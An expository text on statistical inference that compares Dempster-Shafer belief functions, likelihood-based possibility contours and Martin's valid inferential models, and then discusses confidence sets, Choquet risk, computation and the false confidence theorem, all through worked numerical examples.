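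The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether one accepts the requirement to be uninformative, and someone who finds Dempster's data equation convincing has no reason to accept it. Denœux compares belief functions by the probability that the random set contains the whole of a region A. The higher this probability is, the less the evidence excludes. It can't exceed the contour at any point of A, and nested sets reach that limit for every A. Raising the contour also makes the function less informative, but it can be raised only until its peak equals 1. Of all the functions that agree with Bayes when there is a prior, Shafer's is therefore the least informative when there isn't, which is why its belief of 0.561 is so much lower than Dempster's 0.828.

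### When the order of the steps changes the answer

The two methods coincide for a single trial. After one success, the contour is θ, and the likelihood sets run from a uniform random number up to 1, as Dempster's do. The sets also match after one failure. Converting each of the ten trials into a belief function and combining them with Dempster's rule therefore gives Dempster's interval, with belief 0.828 and plausibility 0.945. Multiplying the ten likelihoods first and then converting the product instead gives belief 0.561 and plausibility 1.

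Shafer later rejected the likelihood method because of this inconsistency. Denœux replies that Dempster's rule may be the wrong tool for independent observations. Possibility theory has a different rule that multiplies the contours and rescales the product to a peak of 1. With that rule, the order makes no difference. But Denœux admits that nobody has convincingly explained why Dempster's rule should fail here, and different kinds of evidence may need different rules.

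The difference can matter in practice. Denœux analyses a trial of the drug ramipril in which 834 of 1,004 treated heart-attack patients survived, against 760 of 982 on placebo. Forming a likelihood-based random set for each group and drawing the two independently gives a plausibility of about 0.023 that the survival rates are equal. Treating all the patients as one data set, and dividing the highest likelihood with equal rates by the highest likelihood overall, gives about 0.006. Both results point towards a difference in survival, but the first plausibility is more than three times the second.

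### Objections to the data equation and to nested sets

Many data equations produce the same statistical model. Nobody can observe U, so Denœux sees no clear way to argue for one equation over another except on practical grounds. Cuzzolin counts this among the more fundamental problems with Dempster's approach.

In the ten-trial example, we can use a single uniform number U for the total count instead of one for each trial. Let the count be the smallest k for which the probability of k or fewer successes is at least U. This also gives every count its correct probability. When the count is seven, the compatible parameters again form an interval, and each end, taken separately, has the same distribution as before. The hypothesis "θ is above 0.5" therefore still has belief 0.828 and plausibility 0.945. But the ends now move together, which lowers the belief that θ is between 0.6 and 0.8 from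 0.322 to 0.296.

Dempster acknowledged this freedom and described two families of equations. One assumes that the possible observations have a natural order, as in the examples so far. The other treats categories symmetrically by representing members of the population as points of a triangle, or of its higher-dimensional equivalent. The two families agree when there are two categories, but for a normal mean the ordered equation yields Fisher's single probability, while the symmetric one leaves a gap between belief and plausibility. Dempster defended both families on the grounds that they were mathematically simple, and liked the symmetric one because it extends to continuous and multivariate data without further choices.

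The choice of equation has a limited effect. Any valid equation must reproduce the probability of the data under each θ, so with discrete data its contour is always proportional to the likelihood. In that case, all valid equations also give the same posterior when combined with a prior. They differ in which parameter values appear together in a set, and this can change the belief in a region, as in the drop from 0.322 to 0.296.

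The likelihood method avoids this choice but yields only nested sets. Cuzzolin concludes that one should probably regard it as possibilistic inference, since it doesn't use the full expressive power of belief functions. In the table, the hypothesis "θ is above 0.7" gets belief 0 and plausibility 1. It would get the same values after 7,000 successes in 10,000 trials, because the peak of the likelihood would still be on the boundary. Dempster's interval gives some support to both the hypothesis and its negation, which nested sets cannot do.

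In return, the likelihood method is much easier to use. Dempster's method often requires simulation for anything beyond simple models, while the likelihood method requires only maximization. It also gives quantities statisticians already compute. The plausibility of a hypothesis covering many parameter values is the usual likelihood ratio, and the contour for one component of a parameter is its profile likelihood, the highest likelihood for each value of that component.

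### How often the two methods mislead

Neither construction refers to repeated samples, so neither limits how often a true hypothesis gets a low plausibility. Martin and colleagues point out that a rule such as "reject A if its plausibility is below 0.05" has no guaranteed error rate under Dempster's method.

There is no problem for one-sided hypotheses about a success probability. Dempster's plausibility that θ is 0.5 or less is 1 − 0.828 = 0.172, which equals the one-sided p-value for ten fixed trials. But the rule can fail when the hypothesis is that θ equals a single value. If θ is 0.5 and there are 1,000 trials, Dempster's plausibility for "θ is exactly 0.5" is the binomial probability of the observed count. That probability is never more than about 0.025, so the rule would reject this true hypothesis in every possible sample.

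The likelihood method doesn't have that defect, since its contour always reaches 1 somewhere, but it works poorly when there are many parameters. For normal observations with known variance and one unknown mean, the true value gets a plausibility of 0.05 or less in about 1.4% of samples, so the method is conservative. With two unknown means the figure is exactly 5%, and with ten it is about 82%. It rises because the likelihood ratio compares the true values with the best-fitting ones, which fit the noise more closely as parameters are added.

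Dempster's method has still performed well in some applied problems. Edlefsen, Liu and Dempster (2009), in *Estimating Limits from Poisson Counting Data Using Dempster–Shafer Analysis*, entered it in a challenge that grew out of the search for the Higgs particle. Entrants had to set 90% and 99% upper limits on the rate of a signal, using counts that also depended on an unknown background and an unknown detection efficiency. In two of the three tasks, coverage was close to the target unless the signal was too weak. In the third, where the background and efficiency were harder to estimate, the limits were too cautious, covering the true rate about 95% and 99.5% of the time. In a separate simulation, the 90% limits covered the true rate 90.3% of the time on average, while the coverage of Bayesian limits ranged from 86.2% to 90.4% across four priors.

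Those results are good evidence for that model, but they don't carry over to other models. Martin and colleagues instead change the method by enlarging Dempster's random sets until it meets a limit on errors.

### Belief functions as sets of priors

Wasserman (1990), in *Prior Envelopes Based on Belief Functions*, uses a belief function on Θ to represent loosely described prior knowledge, instead of building one from the data. The belief function stands for all the priors in its credal set. Applying Bayes' theorem to each of them gives a set of posteriors, and Wasserman shows how to find the lowest and highest posterior probability of a region A without going through the priors one by one.

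Let L_A(θ) be the likelihood for θ inside A and zero elsewhere. For each outcome u, take the highest value of L_A in the random set Γ(u), and average over u to get the upper expectation E*(L_A). Using the lowest value instead gives the lower expectation E₊(L_A). The bounds are

lowest posterior probability of A = E₊(L_A) / [E₊(L_A) + E*(L_Aᶜ)],

highest posterior probability of A = E*(L_A) / [E*(L_A) + E₊(L_Aᶜ)].

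The lower bound comes from the prior in the set that is least favourable to A. This prior puts any mass that could go outside A on the point outside A with the highest likelihood, and mass confined to A on the point with the lowest likelihood.

Suppose that, before the ten trials, the random set is a single point drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 with probability 0.8, and the whole range with probability 0.2. The credal set then contains every prior that is 80% uniform and 20% anything else, so the prior probability that θ is above 0.5 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. For that hypothesis, the likelihood θ⁷(1 − θ)³ gives, in units of 0.001:

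- E₊(L_A) = 0.8 × 0.6718 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.537
- E*(L_A) = 0.8 × 0.6718 + 0.2 × 2.2236 = 0.982
- E₊(L_Aᶜ) = 0.8 × 0.0858 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.069
- E*(L_Aᶜ) = 0.8 × 0.0858 + 0.2 × 0.9766 = 0.264

The figures 0.6718 and 0.0858 are the areas under the likelihood above and below 0.5, and 2.2236 and 0.9766 are its highest values on each side. After seven successes, the posterior probability that θ is above 0.5 therefore lies between 0.537/0.801 = 0.671 and 0.982/1.051 = 0.935. The purely uniform prior gives 0.887, which is inside that range.

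Here the bounds enclose a set of Bayesian answers, which Dempster's and Shafer's numbers are not meant to do. Cuzzolin considers the approach sound but reports that few people have adopted it, partly because reading belief functions as sets of priors doesn't fit with Dempster's rule. Using that rule to combine the same loose prior with the likelihood-based function gives 0.749 to 0.935, which excludes some of the posteriors that Wasserman's bounds include.

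Wasserman's approach also can't start from total ignorance. If the random set is always the whole range, both lower expectations are zero, and the bounds stay at 0 and 1 after any number of trials. The credal set then includes priors so concentrated on either side of 0.5 that no amount of data can shift their probability to the other side.

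## Calibrated plausibility and the confidence sets it yields

An inferential model is any rule that turns data into a belief and a plausibility for every hypothesis about the parameter. Martin and colleagues wanted these models to be valid, meaning that, for every α, a true hypothesis gets a plausibility of α or less in at most a fraction α of repeated samples. Dempster's method and the likelihood method are both inferential models, but neither is valid. Later work made Dempster's method valid by enlarging its random sets, and then made the likelihood method valid by recalibrating the likelihood. The target is still the true parameter.

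### Predicting the unobserved variable

Martin and Liu (2012), in *Inferential models*, build a valid inferential model in three steps. In the association step, they write down a data equation, as Fisher and Dempster did. In the normal example it is 52 = θ + 2z*, where z* is the value the standard normal variable Z took. Anyone who knew z* could solve for θ.

Martin and Liu differ from Fisher in how they describe z*, which is a fixed but unknown number once the data are observed. Fisher in effect guesses z* with a fresh draw from the normal distribution, but a single draw has probability zero of hitting z* exactly. In the prediction step, Martin and Liu therefore guess with a random set. They draw a new standard normal value Z′ and take every number between −|Z′| and |Z′|. This set misses z* when |Z′| is smaller than |z*|, so the probability of a miss is high only if z* is unusually far from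 zero. That probability is 1 − α or more for only a share α of the values that Z produces. Martin and Liu call a random set valid for predicting the unobserved variable if this share is at most α.

The combination step maps the set to the parameter space. Each z in the set corresponds to θ = 52 − 2z, so the random set of parameters is the interval 52 ± 2|Z′|. This is again the confidence interval with a randomly chosen level, and it gives "θ exceeds 50" a belief of 0.68 and a plausibility of 1, as before.

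The result is valid for the following reason. If A is false, any set of parameters inside A excludes the true θ, which happens exactly when the predicted set excludes z*. The belief in A is therefore at most the probability that the predicted set excludes z*, and this probability is 1 − α or more in at most a fraction α of samples. So a false hypothesis rarely gets a high belief and, by duality, a true hypothesis rarely gets a low plausibility.

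One data equation for the seven successes in ten trials uses a single uniform number U for the total count. If θ is 0.5, a count of seven requires U to lie between 0.828 and 0.945. Dempster's plausibility for θ = 0.5 is the width of that range, 0.117. Martin and Liu's default random set contains all numbers closer to ½ than a fresh uniform draw is. This set reaches the range if the draw is more than 0.328 away from ½, which has probability 0.344, so the plausibility of θ = 0.5 under their method is 0.344. Smaller values of θ require U to be even closer to 1, so 0.344 is also the plausibility that θ is 0.5 or less. The belief that θ is above 0.5 is therefore 0.656, compared with 0.828 under Dempster's method.

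### Why the sets should be nested

Both of these random sets are nested. Martin and Liu prove that for any valid random set and any one hypothesis A, some nested random set gives A at least as much belief, whatever the data.

There is also a more general reason to prefer nesting. No random set can give a hypothesis A a plausibility below the highest contour value in A, and nested sets give it exactly that value. Nested and non-nested sets with the same contour give the true parameter value the same plausibility, so they exclude it equally often. But the non-nested set gives some hypotheses a higher plausibility, and their complements a lower belief, with no benefit. (The argument requires a contour that reaches 1, which Dempster's does not.) Denœux's comparison ranked nested sets as the least informative because it was based on how often the random set contains an entire region. The ranking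 reverses if the criterion is how many hypotheses the data can exclude.

Many random sets satisfy the nesting requirement, and the best one depends on the question. For "θ is above 0.5", one can predict U with the set of all numbers below a fresh uniform draw. The contour at θ is then the probability of seven or more successes, and the belief in "θ is above 0.5" goes back up to 0.828, this time with a guarantee. However, the plausibility of θ = 0.95 rises from 0.023 under the default set to 0.999, because the one-sided set can never exclude high values.

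Martin (2025) lists this in *Possibilistic inferential models* as one of three obstacles that kept the three-step method from wide use. The other two are that the data equation is also not unique, and that with many observations one first has to reduce the number of unobserved variables, often by hand.

### A contour calculated from the likelihood

The later construction avoids all three obstacles because it needs no data equation. Write s for the observed data and ρ(s, θ) for the relative likelihood, the likelihood of θ divided by its maximum, which Shafer's method uses as the contour. Martin uses it only to rank parameter values by how well they fit, and then asks how unusual the observed ranking would be:

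pl(θ) = Pr_θ( ρ(S, θ) ≤ ρ(s, θ) ),

where S is a new sample generated by θ. In words, the contour at θ is the probability, if θ is true, of data that fit θ no better than the actual data do. The contour equals 1 at the maximum likelihood estimate, and it determines the belief and plausibility of every region in the same way as for nested sets.

For ten trials and θ = 0.5, the calculation needs only the eleven possible counts:

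| Number of successes | Relative likelihood of 0.5 | Probability if θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.246 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.818 | 0.410 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.439 | 0.234 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| 1 or 9 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 0 or 10 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The outcomes in the last four rows fit θ = 0.5 no better than seven successes do. Their probabilities add up to 352/1024, or 0.344, which is the contour's value at 0.5. The contour is no higher at any smaller θ, so the belief in "θ is above 0.5" is again 1 − 0.344 = 0.656, compared with 0.561 from the uncalibrated likelihood.

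Because counts are whole numbers, the contour has jumps. Just below 0.5, three successes fits slightly better than seven, so it drops out of the sum and the contour falls to 0.227. "θ is at least 0.5" therefore has a belief of 0.773, while "θ is above 0.5" has a belief of only 0.656. With continuous data, such as the normal average, the contour doesn't have these jumps.

Calibration also puts different problems on the same scale. A contour value of 0.05 corresponds to a relative likelihood of about 0.15 with one unknown normal mean and about 0.0001 with ten. The likelihood method does not adjust for this difference, which is why it gave misleading results so often when there were many parameters. The calibrated contour gives the true values a plausibility of 0.05 or less in exactly 5% of samples, however many means there are.

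Ranking parameters by their empirical risk instead of a likelihood also gives a contour for the best parameter, but calibrating this contour requires the bootstrap, which a later section describes.

### The proof of validity and what follows from it

Fix the true parameter θ. Over repeated samples, the relative likelihood T = ρ(S, θ) is a random number. Let G(t) be the probability that T is at most t. By definition, the contour at θ is G(T), the position of T within its own distribution. If T is continuous, G(T) is uniform between 0 and 1, a fact known as the probability integral transform. The reason is that G(T) ≤ α exactly when T falls among the lowest share α of its values. If T has jumps, G(T) can only be α or less in a smaller share of samples. Either way,

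Pr_θ( pl(θ) ≤ α ) ≤ α for every θ and every α.

In the ten-trial example with θ = 0.5, the contour at the true value can only be 0.002, 0.021, 0.109, 0.344, 0.754 or 1, so it is 0.05 or less in just 2.1% of samples.

This inequality extends from single parameter values to every hypothesis A. If A is true, it contains the true value θ, so pl(A) is at least pl(θ), and pl(A) can be α or less only when pl(θ) is too. A test that rejects A when pl(A) is α or less therefore rejects a true hypothesis in at most a fraction α of samples. The same contour gives such a test for every A.

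The contour also yields confidence sets. Let C_α be the set of parameters whose contour value is at least α. It excludes the true θ only when pl(θ) is below α, so it is a confidence set of level 1 − α. In the normal example, C_α for α = 0.05 is the usual interval from 48.08 to 55.92. After seven successes in ten trials, it runs from about 0.38 to 0.91.

Calibration also limits how often a false hypothesis gets a high belief. If A is false, its opposite is true, so the opposite has plausibility α or less in at most a share α of samples. The belief in A is one minus the plausibility of its opposite, so a false A gets a belief of 1 − α or more in at most a share α of samples. No posterior distribution with an ordinary density can meet this limit for all hypotheses, as the next section discusses.

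The same α appears on both sides of the inequality, although one could allow a different error rate for each level of plausibility. Martin justifies this by arguing that a probability of 0.1 should mean the same thing to a person whether it concerns tomorrow's weather or the reliability of an inference. Someone who regards 0.05 as small should expect a plausibility that small to be misleading about that rarely.

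### Hypotheses chosen after seeing the data

The usual guarantee for a test assumes that the researcher chose the hypothesis before looking at the data, but the contour's guarantee also holds for hypotheses chosen afterward. No true hypothesis is less plausible than the one containing only θ, so at least one true hypothesis has a plausibility of α or less exactly when pl(θ) ≤ α, which has probability at most α. A researcher can therefore search through any number of hypotheses and reject those with a plausibility of α or less. With probability at least 1 − α, none of the rejected hypotheses is true.

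Kim and Zhai (2026), in *Possibilistic Radial Transport for Approximate IM Inference*, see the freedom to keep changing the question, with α fixed, as a remedy for the frustration of collecting data and getting no clear answer. In their example, the question is how many more years a woman's level of a hormone linked to egg supply will stay above a reference value. For each of 160 synthetic patients, they report the largest k for which the claim "at least k years remain" has a belief of 0.95 or more. They reject the claim for values of k where its plausibility is 0.05 or less, and withhold judgement for values in between. Using their approximate contours, they withhold judgement in 46% of cases and make no wrong decisions.

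This protection reduces power when the hypothesis concerns only one feature of a larger parameter. Patriota's measure loses power for the same reason, since it also takes the highest value over a region. Martin's example uses Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of plants, with one plant in each pair cross-fertilized and the other self-fertilized. Martin models the height difference as normal with unknown mean and standard deviation. Taking the highest value of the two-parameter contour over all standard deviations gives the hypothesis of zero mean difference a plausibility of roughly 0.12, by a large-sample approximation.

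A researcher who decides in advance to ask only about the mean can do better. Martin then ranks each possible mean by its profile likelihood, the highest likelihood it attains with any standard deviation, and calibrates that ranking. The resulting contour is the p-value function of Student's t-test, which gives a mean difference of zero a plausibility just under 0.05. The guarantee still holds for any hypothesis about the mean, even one chosen after seeing the data, but it is lost if the researcher uses the data to choose which feature to profile.

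### From confidence sets back to contours

Contours can also be built from confidence sets. Suppose a family of confidence sets has one set C_α for each level 1 − α, and the sets shrink as α increases but always have at least one point in common. Under Patriota's rule, the contour at θ is the largest α for which C_α contains θ. If this value is below a given α, then C_α has missed θ, which happens in at most a share α of samples. The contour is therefore valid.

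Martin proves a similar result for tests. Given a test of a hypothesis A, the contour equals the test's p-value everywhere in A and 1 everywhere else. This contour is valid and reproduces the test, although it provides little information about any other question. Martin concludes that every procedure with guaranteed error rates is an inferential model of this kind, apart from unusual ones whose sets are not nested.

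This generality means that validity can't be used to distinguish good confidence procedures from bad ones. In the example of the lost submersible, intervals centred midway between the two bubbles, with lengths proportional to the distance between them, form a nested family of confidence sets whose 50% member is the interval between the bubbles. The contour built from this family assigns a belief of 0.5 to "the hatch is between the bubbles" in every sample, even when the bubbles surface so close together that the hatch is very probably elsewhere.

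Ranking by likelihood avoids this mistake. All possible positions have the same likelihood, so each has plausibility 1, and impossible positions have plausibility 0. The hatch could be anywhere in a 9.5-metre stretch when the bubbles are half a metre apart, and anywhere in a one-metre stretch when they are nine metres apart. Both contours are valid, but validity only limits errors averaged over all samples. The likelihood contour is also reasonable for the sample at hand.

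### Whether this is only a new name for p-values

For a single parameter value, the contour is the p-value of a likelihood-ratio test. Martin accepts this but argues that the theory adds more than vocabulary. Researchers usually calculate p-values for isolated tests, whereas a contour assigns a belief and a plausibility to every hypothesis at once, with a guarantee that covers all of them together. Martin adds that the formula comes from possibility theory and was not designed to match p-values. There, it turns a probability distribution into the possibility measure with the smallest credal set that contains the distribution. The agreement also depends on having no prior information about θ.

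Martin also teaches students that a p-value is the plausibility of the hypothesis given the data, and that a confidence set contains the values that are individually plausible enough. Textbooks warn that a p-value is not the probability of the hypothesis but often don't explain what it is. Martin's interpretation fits how people use these tools, and the mathematics supports it.

The reply successfully defends the interpretation, but it doesn't show that the theory leads to new decisions. As Kim and Zhai note, accepting A at level α requires the confidence set C_α to lie inside A, and rejecting A requires the two to be disjoint. Anyone who has C_α can therefore make the same decisions, including those about hypotheses chosen afterwards, without knowing about belief functions. Belief and plausibility also give the level at which each decision would change.

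### Valid answers that also say something

An inferential model that gives every parameter value a plausibility of 1, whatever the data, is valid because it never rejects anything. So validity has to be combined with a measure of how informative the answers are. If one valid contour lies below another everywhere, it is clearly better, because its confidence sets are smaller at every level. But contours often cross. In the ten-trial example, the one-sided contour was lower than the default one at 0.5 and much higher at 0.95.

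For large samples, a theorem that Ryan Martin and Jonathan Williams proved in 2025 settles the matter for the likelihood-based contour. Under standard smoothness conditions, and with a fixed number of parameters, the contour approaches the one that a normal distribution would give. With one parameter, this limit is

pl(θ) ≈ 2 · [1 − Φ(|θ − θ̂| / σ̂)],

where θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate, σ̂ is its standard error and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The limiting variance equals the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance that an unbiased estimator can have. As the sample grows, one therefore gives up no precision in exchange for exact validity. Raner (2026), in *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models*, points out that nobody has yet proved the same for contours built from predicted random sets.

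Raner proposes a criterion for samples of any size, called Choquet risk after the integral it uses. First choose a penalty Γ(t) for treating t as a candidate value, such as its squared distance from the true parameter. The loss of a contour on one data set is then

loss = ∫₀¹ max{ Γ(t) : t in C_α } dα,

which is the worst penalty in each confidence set, averaged over all levels. The Choquet risk is the expected loss over repeated samples. A different penalty measures the size of the sets and turns the risk into their expected length, averaged over all levels, which equals the expected area under the contour. In the normal example with 25 observations, this area is 3.19. A contour that used only 16 of the observations would be just as valid, but its area would be 3.99. The contour that is always 1 has an infinite area.

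The risk is an average over levels, so confidence sets that are best at every level combine into a contour that is best overall. Raner uses this to extend classical results to contours. In some standard one-parameter models, the classical theory of unbiased tests gives the best contour among those under which no parameter value tends to look more plausible when it is false than when it is true. The likelihood-based contour for the rate of an exponential distribution is an example. For normal observations with known variance, in any number of dimensions, the usual contour has the smallest worst-case risk among all valid contours, for a wide class of penalties that grow with distance from the truth.

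Raner also directly compares two valid contours for the exponential rate, one based on the likelihood and the other symmetric around the estimate on a logarithmic scale. The likelihood-based contour had lower risk under all three penalties tested, though the difference vanished as the sample grew. Such rankings can depend on the penalty and on how one parameterizes the candidates. For example, a contour that is efficient for squared error in θ may not be efficient for squared error in θ². Choquet risk makes the comparison explicit, but the analyst still has to decide which errors matter.

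### Calculating the contour

The contour has a short formula but can take a lot of computation. Outside simple models, the standard method simulates many data sets from each θ and counts how many fit θ no better than the real data do. Each simulated data set requires its own maximum likelihood fit, so with two parameters, a grid of 100 by 100 values and 1,000 simulations at each would take ten million fits. Finding the plausibility of a region then requires searching it for the highest contour value.

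A quick alternative, based on the large-sample theorem, compares −2 log ρ(s, θ) with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per parameter. Martin finds this often quite accurate even in small samples. It works poorly for seven successes in ten trials, where it gives 0.5 a plausibility of 0.20 instead of 0.344 and so raises the belief in "θ is above 0.5" from 0.656 to 0.80.

Martin's 2025 method lies between these two. It samples parameters instead of data sets, using a distribution that gives each confidence set C_α a probability of exactly 1 − α. For each sample, it draws α uniformly between 0 and 1 and then picks a random point on the boundary of C_α. The contour at any θ is approximately the share of sampled points whose likelihood is no higher than that of θ. Because the true boundaries are hard to find, Martin replaces each confidence set with an ellipsoid that encloses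 it, which is reasonable when the contour is close to its normal limit.

For any small ε, Kim and Zhai construct a model, a data set and a hypothesis whose exact plausibility is at most ε but whose plausibility under the ellipsoid method is at least 1 − ε. The ellipsoid method can therefore fail to reject a hypothesis that the exact contour would reject. Kim and Zhai instead train a neural network to produce the sample. The network maps points in a ball to parameter values, sending points near the centre to parameters with a high contour value, so it doesn't need to assume a shape for the confidence sets. Once trained, it can handle new data sets of the same size from the same model.

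Kim and Zhai tested the network and the ellipsoid method on a two-parameter model with strongly curved confidence sets, using 200 simulated data sets at each of three true parameter values. The network's 95% sets covered the truth in 96.5% to 98% of samples, with a median area of about 13, compared with 11.8 for the exact sets. The ellipsoid sets covered it in 99.5% of samples, but their median areas were between 76 and 87. That model is a hard case for ellipsoids, but on a more ordinary gamma model both methods came close to the exact contour. Kim and Zhai give no bounds on the network's error. The proof of validity applies only to the exact contour, so users of either approximation have to check coverage by simulation.

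## Where credible sets agree with plausibility regions, and where posterior probabilities mislead

With a flat prior, the credible interval around 52 was the same as the confidence interval, and the region from a valid contour can match both. Suppose a single observation, x = 1.5, comes from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1. With a flat prior, the posterior is normal with mean 1.5 and variance 1, and its central 95% runs from −0.46 to 3.46. This is also the usual 95% confidence interval. The likelihood-based contour is

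pl(θ) = 2 · [1 − Φ(|1.5 − θ|)],

which is 0.05 or more on exactly the same interval. The three regions also match at every other level.

The two approaches still give different numbers for particular hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Belief | Posterior probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ between −0.46 and 3.46 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| θ above 0 | 0.866 | 0.933 | 1 |
| θ above 2 | 0 | 0.309 | 0.617 |
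| θ outside 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.311 | 0.964 | 1 |

The belief in "θ above 0" is lower than its posterior probability because the contour is two-sided. The contour at 0 is 0.134, the chance of an observation at least 1.5 away from 0 in either direction if θ is 0, so the belief is 1 − 0.134 = 0.866. The posterior probability of "θ is 0 or less" includes only one direction, so it is half as large, 0.067, and the posterior probability of "θ above 0" is 0.933.

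The posterior probability of 0.933 is trustworthy here. If θ is 0, so that "θ above 0" is barely false, the posterior probability of this hypothesis reaches 0.95 in exactly 5% of samples. The belief reaches 0.95 in only 2.5% of them, so it is more conservative than it needs to be for this one question. The posterior probability in the last row of the table is misleading.

### Which distributions lie between belief and plausibility

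In every row, the posterior probability lies between the belief and the plausibility, so this posterior belongs to the contour's credal set. Martin (2026), in *No-prior Bayes reIMagined*, uses a simple test for membership. Let C_α again be the set of parameters whose contour value is at least α, which for a valid contour is a confidence set of level 1 − α. A distribution Q belongs to the credal set exactly when

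Q(C_α) ≥ 1 − α for every α.

Suppose first that Q never gives a region more than its plausibility. Every parameter outside C_α has a contour value below α, so the region outside C_α has plausibility at most α. Q therefore gives that region at most α, which leaves at least 1 − α for C_α. For the converse, suppose Q gives every C_α at least 1 − α, and take any region A and any α above pl(A). Every point of A has a contour value below α, so A lies outside C_α and Q(A) is at most α. This holds for every α above pl(A), so Q(A) is at most pl(A).

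The flat-prior posterior passes the test with equality at every level. A normal distribution with the same mean and half the standard deviation also passes, because it puts more probability in each interval. Martin first calls the members of the credal set confidence distributions, then says "over-confidence distributions" would be more accurate, because they generally give a confidence set more probability than its level.

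Many Bayesian posteriors fail the test. For example, if the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior after observing 1.5 has mean 0.75 and variance ½. It gives the 50% confidence interval a probability of only 0.44 and "θ above 0" a probability of 0.856, slightly less than the belief. The posterior fails because the prior contains information that the contour doesn't use, not because the Bayesian made a mistake.

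### Turning a contour back into a probability distribution

Martin expects most statisticians to keep using probability distributions, and so proposes extracting one from the contour. This distribution, called an inner probabilistic approximation, is a member of the credal set that gives each C_α a probability of exactly 1 − α. Members of this kind are the most spread out in the set. The sampling method from the previous section produces one by picking a random point on the boundary of a randomly chosen C_α.

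With x = 1.5, the boundary consists of two endpoints equally far from 1.5. When the level is random, that distance is distributed as the absolute value of a standard normal variable. Choosing either endpoint with probability ½ gives the distance a random sign, so the chosen endpoint follows the flat-prior posterior.

The requirement does not determine how to choose between the endpoints. Always choosing the upper one also gives every C_α a probability of exactly 1 − α, but then "θ above 0" has probability 1. Always choosing the lower one reduces that probability to 0.866. These two values are the plausibility and belief of "θ above 0", and the posterior probability of 0.933 is halfway between them because the posterior splits evenly between the endpoints. Martin recommends spreading the probability uniformly over the boundary, partly on grounds of indifference and partly because the approximation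 would otherwise not be efficient in large samples.

The match with the flat-prior posterior extends to invariant models, in which certain transformations of the data have the same effect as transforming the parameter. For example, adding 3 to a normal observation with mean θ gives data from the model with mean θ + 3. Each group of such transformations has a default prior, called the right Haar prior. It is flat for shifts and proportional to 1/θ for changes of scale. Martin proves that, under mild conditions, the posterior from this prior is an inner probabilistic approximation of the likelihood-based contour.

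In one of Martin's examples, seven exponential observations add up to 14. The posterior under the prior 1/θ, the distribution that splits evenly between endpoints, and a third that splits 45–55 differ slightly, but each gives every confidence set the correct probability. In another example, the data are 25 directions on a circle, as in studies of wind or animal movement. Rotating all the directions rotates the mean direction, so the theorem applies if the spread is known.

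If a posterior gives C_α a probability of exactly 1 − α, then C_α is a credible set with guaranteed coverage. Other credible sets from that posterior don't necessarily have the same guarantee. Martin proves it for sets built by ranking parameters in the same order as the contour. The most common choice, the region of highest posterior density, may use a different order, though the difference often disappears as the sample grows.

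Outside invariant models, agreement is usually only approximate. In *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"*, a reply to D. A. S. Fraser, Robert (2011) calls the disagreement between Bayesian and confidence regions usually quite limited. Their coverage statements agree up to an error that shrinks at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n. Robert adds that this does not carry over to tests.

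### The false confidence theorem

Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson published a theorem in 2019 about what posteriors do with false hypotheses. It covers any method that turns a sample S into a probability distribution Q_S over Θ with a bounded density, whether the method is Bayesian, fiducial or something else. Fix the true parameter θ, a small α and a frequency p as close to 1 as desired. Then there is a region A that does not contain θ for which

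Pr_θ( Q_S(A) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ p.

The method gives a false hypothesis a probability of at least 1 − α in at least a proportion p of samples, whereas a valid method does so in at most a proportion α.

The proof uses a small ball around θ. Q_S gives this ball a probability of at most the ball's volume times the highest value of the density. That value changes from sample to sample but is always finite, so some number K exceeds it in at least a share p of samples. We can choose the ball small enough that K times its volume is at most α. In those samples, the ball has probability at most α, so the region outside it, which excludes θ, has probability at least 1 − α.

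The last row of the table is an example. Suppose the true mean is 1.05, so the hypothesis "θ is outside 1.0 to 1.1" is false. The posterior density is at most 0.399 and the interval is 0.1 wide, so the posterior probability of the interval is at most 0.04, and that of the false hypothesis is at least 0.96, whatever x is. The belief in the false hypothesis is 1 minus the highest contour value in the interval. This is about 0.31 at x = 1.5, and it reaches 0.95 in only 4.4% of repeated samples.

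*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) explains how a false hypothesis can get a high posterior probability. The hypothesis consists of many small pieces, all false, that the data have not completely refuted. Each piece keeps a little posterior probability, and the sum can be large. If the region outside 1.0 to 1.1 is cut into strips of width 0.1, no strip has a probability above 0.04, but together they have at least 0.96. A contour takes a maximum instead of a sum, so adding poorly supported pieces to a hypothesis can't make it well supported. Belief that the value lies outside 1.0 to 1.1 requires every value inside that interval to fit the data badly, and 1.1 fits an observation of 1.5 quite well.

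Because of this caution, the belief often stays below 0.95 even when the hypothesis is true. If θ is 2, which is outside 1.0 to 1.1, the belief reaches 0.95 in only about 15% of samples. More data help both methods. With 10,000 observations, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.01, so if the true mean is 1.05, the posterior puts almost all its probability inside the interval. The theorem still holds at that sample size, but it needs a much narrower interval.

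The theorem also applies to inner probabilistic approximations whenever their density is bounded, because they are probability distributions. Martin acknowledges that they can keep only some of the contour's guarantees.

### Are the affected hypotheses trivial?

One objection is that it is unfair to build the proof's hypothesis around the truth. *The false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have given a probability close to 1 to the bullet landing outside that circle, and that probability was reasonable even though the bullet landed inside.

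This is a fair description of the proof, and the theorem's supporters concede much of it. In *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, Carmichael and Williams (2018) say that the mere existence of such regions is no immediate cause for concern. In *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, Martin (2024) grants that it is in a sense "obvious", which is partly why most statisticians haven't taken the theorem very seriously.

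Martin's review of inferential models replies that small hypotheses can be true and large ones false, so the size of a region shouldn't affect how reliably a method treats it. This assumes what a Bayesian would dispute, since a Bayesian considers a small region improbable unless the prior gives it more weight. The reply works better against someone who has no prior and chose a flat one for convenience, because that person has no evidence that large regions are more likely to contain the truth.

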